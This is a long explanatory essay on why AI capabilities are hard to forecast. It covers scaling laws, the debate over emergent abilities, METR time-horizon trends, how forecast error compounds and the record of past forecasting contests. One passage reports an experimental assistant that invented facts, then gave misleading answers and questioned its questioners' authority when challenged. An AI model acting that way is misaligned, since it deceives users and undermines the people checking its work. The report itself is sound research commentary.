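### From average error to a single ability

Loss is an average over every kind of text, and any one ability affects only a tiny part of that text. Suppose one prediction in a million is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses digits at random has a loss of 2.3 on each of these predictions, and a model that has mastered addition has a loss close to 0. Learning to add would therefore lower the overall loss by about 0.000002, which is too small to see on a graph of the overall loss.

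*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) compares predicting a model's specific abilities to predicting the weather on a particular day, which is harder than predicting the average for a season. One example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%.

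Ganguli and colleagues also explain why companies kept building models whose abilities they could not predict. Loss falls reliably as spending rises, and lower loss tends to improve average results across many tasks. That makes a large investment less risky, even if nobody can say which tasks will improve. The company may still have little idea what harm the model could do.

Models with the same loss tend to get similar test scores, according to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), but the relationship is loose. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work showing that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in what they can do. A forecaster therefore needs a second formula in the traditional method, described in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), which predicts loss from computing power and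 then predicts the test score from the loss. The first step is well established, but researchers disagree on how to do the second.

### A task with ten steps

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. If a task has ten steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, then the chance of completing the task is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

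| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 60% has made real progress, but it would probably score zero both times on a benchmark of 100 multi-step tasks. A rise from 90% to 99% looks smaller, but it turns a model that usually fails such tasks into one that usually succeeds. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would see years of failure followed by sudden success.

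*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports how 19 models scored on a benchmark of multi-step questions in Korean. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations scored near zero, and above that level scores rose suddenly. The researchers used the weaker models' results to predict how well the stronger ones would do at each step. The predictions were accurate for every step except the last, even though in one set of questions that step was only a simple division. The researchers suggest that mistakes had accumulated over the earlier steps.

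### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The paper collects dozens of examples. In a typical one, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, after which they score well above chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

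People can easily mistake an ability that appears only in larger models for one that such models can never have. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or its training to predict the next word might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a much larger model of broadly the same design, and it scored well above chance.

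Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jump usually comes from how researchers score the models. Their argument is the ten-step example applied to text. If a model must get five digits right to earn any credit, its score is roughly the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the fifth power. That chance can improve smoothly while the score stays near zero and then jumps.

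"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps in ability come from how ability is measured. When the answers were scored by how many digits were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, the sudden jump became a steady improvement as the models grew. Giving the models many more sums showed that even the small ones sometimes got the whole answer right. The earlier tests had been too short to tell a low success rate from zero.

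Schaeffer and colleagues then found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, appeared under two ways of scoring. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. For one family of models, the jumps disappeared when the team used the Brier score, which also counts how much probability the model gave to the correct option.

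The paper makes a strong case that many published jumps in scores reflect the test more than the model. But Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation and found it incomplete. Many of their examples were multiple-choice questions, where a model picks one answer and so cannot lose credit for getting a string of digits nearly right. They had also measured the loss on the correct answers to six tasks and found that it improved even in small models that scored no better than chance. This showed that the models were improving, but not when their scores would start to rise.

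Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a smooth measure can improve without any gain in ability. On a benchmark with four options per question, the original Brier score adds up the squared errors for all four options, so lower is better. A model that always puts 100% on the first option averages 1.5, while a model that always puts 25% on each option gets 0.75. The second model's score is twice as good, but neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

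Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, the models scored at chance until their loss fell below a certain threshold, and this threshold remained when performance was measured on smoother scales. If that is right, loss is a better guide than size to when an ability will appear. But a forecaster still has to know the threshold, and nobody knows it for a new ability until some model has passed it.

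More recent evidence points to real jumps inside models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small language models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random weights. In one task, the model had to detect that a sequence was repeating and continue it. The researchers tracked the probability the model gave to the correct next piece, a smooth measure of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. This probability stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next.

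The jump came at a different point in each run, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, and larger models learned sooner on average. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to the parts of the network that select which earlier text to use. When they copied the selections from just after the jump into the version of the model from just before it, the earlier version gained most of the missing ability.

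The experiment shows that two models with the same design, size and data can learn different things by chance, a difference that no formula based only on size and data could predict. It does not show that large models gain complex abilities in the same way, because these models were tiny and the jumps occurred during training rather than between models of different sizes.

### What a better metric can and cannot fix

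Giving partial credit removes the surprise that all-or-nothing tests create. Someone who had scored GPT-3's sums digit by digit would have had good reason to expect it to learn addition. This helps forecasters only if they break the task into parts before the ability appears, because a smooth measure found afterward explains the jump without having predicted it. Breaking a task into parts is also much harder for a legal brief than for a sum.

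A better metric doesn't remove jumps in the probability of the correct answer itself, such as those in the experiment by Baherwani and colleagues. A better metric also makes little difference to users, who generally need the whole task done. An accountant can't use a five-digit total with one wrong digit. If a model goes from 11% to 90% on whole tasks, people's work can change abruptly even though the model improved gradually at each step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, but a planner can prepare for sudden changes in how useful models are without settling that dispute.

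### Why benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve

Benchmark scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so steady improvement in the underlying ability usually produces an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the bottom is at about 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

This curve is easier to understand in terms of odds, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Suppose a model's score starts at 2% and its odds double every few months. Its scores would be roughly 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and 91%. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two scores would expect a final score of about 20%.

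A rise from 2% to 4% can therefore represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The odds roughly double in both cases, whereas going from 10% to 12% raises them by less than a quarter. Todd says his forecasts were too low partly because he did not fully appreciate this in early 2025. Near the top of the curve, a model that goes from 96% to 98% has halved its errors, even though the small gain may look like stagnation.

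Knowing that scores follow an S-shaped curve is not enough to forecast them well. If every model so far has scored near zero, many S-shaped curves fit the results equally well, and some rise much sooner than others. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted such a curve to the scores of the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family on problems from a mathematics competition. The curve predicted that the largest model would score close to 100%, but that model scored 12%.

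### How accurate are forecasts of test scores?

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 showed the smooth improvement that makes extrapolation possible. As models improved at predicting text, scores on the other 28 got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be useful.

Small differences in how researchers set up a test could also change the trend. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, one team's scores moved up and down as loss improved, while another's followed a smooth curve. The teams had used some of the same training text, but they tested different models and used different question formats, with different numbers of answer options. Lourie and colleagues stress that they are describing current practice and that better techniques may make these forecasts more reliable.

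Other studies report much smaller errors, mostly on easier problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a program that predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped curves. But the program uses the model's accuracy so far, which makes the problem easier than predicting accuracy before any has been measured. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also reports low errors when predicting scores on 14 popular benchmarks from loss.

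Even the best formula will leave some forecast error, because a model's score varies between copies saved near the end of the same training run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats this variation as a rough lower limit on forecast error. It also finds that some single benchmarks, including two that ask for short factual answers, are easier to predict than an average of many. This suggests that developers could forecast accuracy on some kinds of factual questions if they measured it consistently.

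Forecasts are hardest to make, and would be most valuable, for tests on which small models score almost nothing. Van Adrichem and colleagues have partly solved this problem by showing models part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, and gradually increasing the amount of help. A small model that scores zero without help may get some answers right when it is shown half the solution. Scores rise smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model, so the researchers can fit one formula to all the results and use it to predict how a larger model will score without help.

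They tried this on school arithmetic problems, a mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam. Hints cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In the best-controlled test, they forecast a model's arithmetic score from other models that had used at most a thousandth of its computing power. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%, while the standard method's forecast was 13 points too low. In that version of the method, a stronger model supplied the hints.

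The method depends on training several models at each size. The average error in this test was 3.3 points with three runs at most of the sizes, but 10.2 with only one run, which fits the finding that chance affects what a model learns. Few outsiders can afford to repeat these training runs. Only one of the five model families in the study was built to compare sizes under a single training recipe, so the results for the other four are harder to interpret.

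An error of four points would be excellent for an expert survey, but those surveys asked about a distant future, while these studies predict how the next, larger model in a known family will score on an existing test. Over ten years, developers will also change their training methods, and no formula fitted to today's models includes those changes.

### Abilities and faults that nobody had tested

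All these methods need a benchmark, so they can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. Wei and colleagues wrote that "we likely do not know the full scope" of the tasks that language models can perform from a few examples. A model picks up these abilities while learning to predict text, without developers choosing each one, and they may go unnoticed until a user makes the right request.

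Ganguli and colleagues showed this with a task they thought no language model should do. They gave models short descriptions of people arrested in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% for COMPAS, a program designed to estimate this risk. The model also wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and the loss curve did not show that they could or that they would be biased.

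Faults can follow smooth trends. The same team found that rude and disrespectful language increased steadily with model size. A forecaster could have extended that trend, but only after someone had decided that rudeness was worth measuring.

A model's loss is of little help in predicting hallucination, even though it measures error. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the next piece of text, so predicting the wrong adjective can raise it as much as predicting the wrong date. It can fall because the model has learned more facts or because it has become better at imitating the style of people who know them. The formula also describes the base model, whereas how often a chatbot answers "I don't know" depends heavily on later training.

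Some relevant tests existed before ChatGPT. Wei and colleagues reported that only the largest Gopher model did clearly better than chance on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit false answers. But TruthfulQA was built from questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong, so no one could tell from the scores how often a chatbot would invent a court case or a reference in ordinary use.

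By February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's launch, Ganguli and colleagues had seen an experimental assistant invent facts. They asked it to say something offensive, and it listed embarrassing incidents involving other AI systems, getting some of the details wrong. When they asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned their authority. The team warned that open-ended answers may contain factual errors and called for ways to measure accuracy as models grow.

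A year later, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss very precisely but published no forecast of how often the model would invent facts. The company reported that further training of the base model had improved GPT-4's results on factuality tests. It also warned that GPT-4 still hallucinated and that users should take great care.

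## How forecast error grows over ten years

The best methods for forecasting test scores predict only how the next, larger model in a known family will score. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, compares looking much further ahead to looking into fog. He explained the comparison in a talk to a business audience a few weeks after winning the prize, which is transcribed in Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*.

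A driver at night often follows the tail lights of the car in front. In clear air, the brightness of the lights falls with the square of the distance, so at three times the distance they are one-ninth as bright. In fog, every yard removes the same fraction of the remaining light. Hinton said that a driver who can see clearly at 100 yards assumes that something will be visible at 200, and then sees nothing. If the fog removes 90% of the light every 100 yards, a tenth gets through at 100 yards, a hundredth at 200, and one part in ten billion at 1,000.

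CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting* quotes Hinton as saying that people can see AI's future clearly for "maybe one or two years", and that whatever happens in ten years "is something we can't predict now".

Hinton's explanation is that people are not used to exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. That can't be the whole reason, because exponential growth at a known rate is predictable. His interviewer offered a riddle about a pond where the lilies double every day and cover the water on the 30th day. People tend to guess that the pond is half covered around the 15th day, but anyone who knows the doubling time can work out that it is the 29th. The far future becomes unpredictable when the growth rate is uncertain, because the effect of an error in the rate is small at first but compounds in every period.

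### How a small error in the rate compounds

METR measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take humans. Suppose one forecaster expects this length to double every 7 months and another expects it to double every 4.

| Years ahead | Growth at 7 months per doubling | Growth at 4 months per doubling | Ratio of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 times | 8 times | 2.4 |
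| 2 | 11 times | 64 times | 5.9 |
| 5 | 380 times | 33,000 times | 86 |
| 10 | 145,000 times | 1.07 billion times | 7,400 |

The ratio between the two forecasts after ten years is their ratio after one year raised to the tenth power. A difference that a planner could ignore in the first year grows until the tenth-year forecasts are too far apart to be useful together.

An error in the starting point, unlike one in the doubling time, does not grow over the forecast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (November 2026), found that a systematic error in the human working times could make every task length 2.3 times too long or too short. That error would still be a factor of 2.3 after ten years. The doubling time varied much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the true figure is 4.4 months instead of 4, the ten-year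 forecast is 6.6 times too high.

As long as the trend holds, it is easier to forecast when AI will reach a particular milestone than what it will be able to do in a given year. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best agents can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. A task of one working year is 50 times longer, or 5.6 doublings away, which takes just under two years at the faster rate and a little over three at the slower one. A task of forty working years is 3.7 or 6.4 years away. The slower date is always 1.75 times as distant as the faster one. Hinton's fog therefore applies better to the question of what AI will be able to do in 2036 than to the question of when it will reach a particular milestone.

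The task lengths forecast for ten years out are also too long to measure by timing people. Starting from tasks that take a working week, the slower forecaster expects AI in 2036 to complete tasks that would take one person 2,900 years, and the faster forecaster expects 21 million years. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

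### METR's own estimates of the doubling time

The gap between 4 and 7 months is real. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and Faisal gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

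METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. Forecasts based on the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 2.2 after one year and about 2,800 after ten. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. For the January update, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-tested some existing models, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not improved, but extending the old and new trends for ten years gives forecasts more than 50 times apart.

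*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to a different benchmark, finds that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 4.8 months. It estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could handle tasks of about 38 hours. METR's estimate for the same model was about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is also easier to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR estimates a time horizon of about 4 minutes for the original GPT-4 and about an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released nearly two years later. The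 time horizon may have grown so fast between them partly because tasks between 2 and 30 minutes differ so little in difficulty.

### A random walk with drift

So far the only source of error has been a fixed but unknown rate. Technologies also have good and bad years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled both kinds of error and tested the result on historical data about costs. Their model is a random walk with drift:

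*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year *t*, *μ* is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive than expected this year, the extra 20% carries over into every later year.

The forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *τ* years ahead. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, the average squared error is

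*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* inside the last bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The *τ*²/*m* comes from error in the estimated drift, which compounds over the forecast period. The fraction in front accounts for the difficulty of estimating *K* from a short record.

With five yearly changes to work from, the shocks contribute 1 and the drift error 0.2 to a one-year forecast. At ten years they contribute 10 and 20, so most of the error comes from the drift estimate. The typical error in the logarithm is five times as large at ten years as at one. For solar panels, whose *K* is about 0.15, the typical error is a factor of about 1.3 after one year and 3.2 after ten. With the 33 years of solar panel data that Farmer and Lafond had, the formula's ten-year factor falls to about 1.75.

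To test the model, Farmer and Lafond took 53 technologies, including transistors, acrylic fibre and Japanese beer, and made forecasts from each point in the past using only the previous six years of cost data. They compared 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, with what had happened. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. When they allowed for this, the model matched the data well. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast.

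This is the best evidence that long-range forecasts of technology can include accurate estimates of their own error. However, Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to leave out.

Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. In the fitted line, the shock size, *K*, is 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in the logarithm. A task length that doubles every 7 months improves by 1.19 a year on this scale, compared with 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the data. Extending the line to AI gives a *K* of about 0.92. With seven years of data, the formula implies a typical error of a factor of 3.3 after one year and about 260 after ten. This estimate is rough because task length is not a cost. The true shocks may also be smaller,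 since METR described its original trend as smooth.

Forecasters cannot avoid these errors just by using a second kind of trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product factories had made. When one forecast was too high, the other was usually too high by a similar amount, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

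### When several things all have to happen

Many ten-year forecasts depend more on a chain of events than on a single number. For a 2016 forecast of a product like ChatGPT by 2022 to come true, researchers had to find a network design that kept improving with size, companies had to pay for enormous training runs, the web had to supply enough text, further training had to make the model follow instructions, and a company had to release it to everyone. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five was 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

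When a forecast depends on five steps all happening, small differences in the probability of each step become large differences in the result. If each step has a 70% chance, the chance of all five is 17%; at 90% per step, it is 59%. Forecasters can therefore reach very different conclusions even when each of them is reasonable about every step.

The same arithmetic can mislead people into thinking that little will happen. If three unrelated routes lead to a similar product and each has a 33% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. A broad outcome that can happen in several ways may therefore be more likely than any one detailed story about it, even though each of those stories is less likely than it feels.

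### New training methods

In Farmer and Lafond's model, the drift is constant. If the drift changes at random from year to year, the squared error eventually grows with the cube of the horizon, and the typical error at ten years is about 32 times the error at one year. Farmer and Lafond did not need such a steep increase to fit their cost data, but the trend in AI has already changed within its short record.

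In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, task length had been growing about 3 times a year, and in 2024 the rate rose to about 10 times a year. METR noticed a possible change when it first published the trend in 2025, but it had only six data points. Nobody could have found the new rate in the older data, and even after the change it took time to confirm.

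The same commentary predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began with a small share of developers' computing power, so they could increase it very quickly. A company that devotes 1% of its computing power to a method can raise that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips, but once the share reaches 50%, the company can only double the amount. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase each year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

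The new method, reinforcement learning, also made AI improve at different rates on different tasks, because it works best where software can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's new tests included work that requires judgement. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A ten-year forecast for software and one for management may need different growth rates.

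Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even the software trend misrepresents real work. He compared extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If real work followed the same trend, with task lengths doubling every 4 months, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 20 months. Naam thinks real work is on a slower trend, because the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. If he is right, the delay will keep growing, although a few months of data cannot establish a ten-year rate.

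### Money that follows success

Scaling laws don't predict how much computing power investors will pay for, which depends partly on earlier results. Hinton recalls that neural networks were disappointing in the 1980s mainly because they were too small. Saying then that a network would work if it were a million times bigger and had a million times more data would have sounded like "a pathetic excuse". It was true, but nobody was going to pay for such a network until smaller ones had succeeded.

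In 2026 successful AI companies raised money easily, and Newsroom America describes Anthropic's initial public offering as a blockbuster. Investment speeds up progress, which attracts more investment. A disappointing year could reduce investment, which would slow progress and discourage investors further. Spending also cannot keep doubling every year for a decade, since a company that began at $10 billion a year would end at about $10 trillion. A forecaster who extends the present trend to 2036 is assuming either that spending can keep doubling or that something else will drive progress instead.

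### AI that speeds up AI research

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Even if the pace then stayed constant, that range means the next ten years could bring anywhere from 13 to 30 years of progress at the old rate.

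Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Readers cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

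The result surprised even people who had expected AI to speed up research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had published a new forecast less than three months earlier. The group's later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's findings imply that AI has made progress 1.7 times faster. The most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. All the group's forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027. If specialists can misjudge the pace of progress this badly over three months, a ten-year forecast has to allow for much larger errors.

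Whether the acceleration continues matters more than its present size. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Better AI supplies more research labour, but experiments also need computing power, and a shortage of it could limit progress. The pace has already doubled, so this limit does not prevent every large speed-up, but it could still take effect later. METR found no obvious obstacle over the next year, but that is weak evidence about the remaining nine years of a ten-year forecast.

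### Political limits

Lifland and colleagues forecast 2027 on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In the same post they urge companies to pause or slow their most advanced work and want governments to reach an international agreement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) shows that such demands were part of ordinary news coverage by November.

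A forecast of fast AI progress can help bring about limits on that progress, which then make the forecast wrong. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes the same problem in forecasts of risk. If forecasters announce a high risk and people respond by reducing it, the event does not happen and the forecasters look mistaken. They could instead forecast what would happen if nobody acted, but once people have acted, nobody can score that forecast.

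### The record in other fields

Political forecasters have done poorly at long range. *Hurdles of using forecasting* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who wrote in 2015 that there was "no evidence" that people could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. In his earlier study, experts' accuracy had declined toward chance by about five years out.

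Tetlock and colleagues reported a better result in 2023. Experts forecasting slow-moving matters in world politics 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. However, a low score is easy to get when events are rare. If 8% of the events happened, a person who said "8%" every time would also score about 0.07. Borders and alliances also tend to stay the same, so a forecaster can do well by expecting little change, an approach that would work poorly for AI.

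In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed studies of long-range forecasting for the funder Open Philanthropy and concluded that they were too weak to show how well people can make such forecasts. The old forecasts were often too vague to score and rarely included probabilities, and it was hard to tell how difficult the questions had been.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the most favourable result. Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements from the 1990s about what would exist by 2020, from sources including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists marked each statement from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons,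 vehicles and other physical technology.

Kott and Perconti also describe a 2013 study with much worse results, in which Fye and colleagues found that 38% to 39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. The two studies defined success differently. Fye's team allowed a forecast's timing to be off by up to 30% of its horizon, or three years for a ten-year forecast. Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist by 2020, so a system that arrived in 2005 counted as a complete success.

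Kott and Perconti's method also leaves out technologies that nobody forecast. They call this perhaps their most profound limitation, and warn that failing to foresee a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one. Under their rules, a list of AI forecasts from 2016 would score no lower for omitting a chatbot that invents facts.

### Is AI harder than other fields?

Of the twelve milestones scored earlier from Grace's 2016 survey, nine came before the predicted date and three came after it. Kott and Perconti's rule counts early arrivals as correct, so as a rough comparison, the panel scores 75%, almost the same as the military forecasters. The forecasts counted as correct include those for the mathematics milestones, which were decades off.

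The panel does much worse under Fye's stricter rule. Only poker, simple factual questions and, narrowly, the school essay arrived close enough to the predicted year. Seven other milestones missed, and the June 2023 grades are not enough to score folding laundry and StarCraft. Three of the eight milestones with a clear result and a forecast of about ten years or less met the rule. That is 38%, the same rate Fye's team found for technology in general. Because there are so few milestones, the close match is partly luck, but the comparison gives no sign that AI researchers were unusually bad at forecasting dates.

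Some history even suggests that AI should be easier to forecast. In a 2002 study summarised by Kott and Perconti, Albright checked predictions made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright thought the difference came from steady trends in the cost and power of computers, which AI also depends on.

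Extrapolating past trends helps most when the thing being forecast has an agreed measure. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which extended the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a computer would overtake the world champion in 1997. Chess had one rating scale for people and machines, and the forecast covered only two years. Most forecasts of AI have concerned general intelligence, for which no such scale exists.

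Hinton has both underestimated and overestimated the pace of AI. He said that even enthusiasts for neural networks in 2010 would not have believed that a program like GPT-4 could arrive within 14 years. In 2016 he predicted that radiologists would be unnecessary in five years, or perhaps ten, and he now thinks he was wrong by a factor of two or three. He expects AI to read almost all medical scans by the mid-2030s, with a doctor checking the results. This forecast changes the radiologist's role as well as the date, and a hospital needs to know both to decide how many radiologists to train.

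## How forecasts one to four years ahead have fared

Hinton thinks people can see AI's future clearly for a year or two. This can be checked against several forecasting contests whose organisers asked for predictions one to four years ahead, mostly about benchmark scores. Many of the results are now in.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, with $5,000 in prizes for each. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would have on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two most important benchmarks were MATH, a collection of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects.

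*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the contest's first results. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the score was about 68%. Both results were far outside the range the forecasters had thought likely. They also somewhat underestimated progress on a video benchmark, but overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the system.

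The same forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high. It happened three years early.

Google released the system that scored 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. If it had waited one more day, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. The size of the miss was therefore partly luck. But the forecast would have misled a school or company planning for the summer of 2022 just as badly either way.

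Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but almost certainly not the MATH one. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score for 2026 without that limit. The group gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% by then.

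Steinhardt suspects that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, though he had no recorded forecasts to prove it. When his team first released MATH, one person told them it was pointless because its problems were far beyond what AI could do.

Some forecasters did better in the second year. Steinhardt entered his own forecasts in July 2022, about two weeks after Google's result. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH score reached 69.6% by June 2023. He had given a 41% chance to that score or lower, so the result was near the middle of his range. He and the crowd on Metaculus were also close on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. In July 2022 their median for the following June was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would give 74.2%.

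All of these were forecasts for about a year ahead. The second year was easier to forecast, probably because anyone following the field had just seen the MATH score jump by more than 40 points.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, and others were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, and people who disagreed tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

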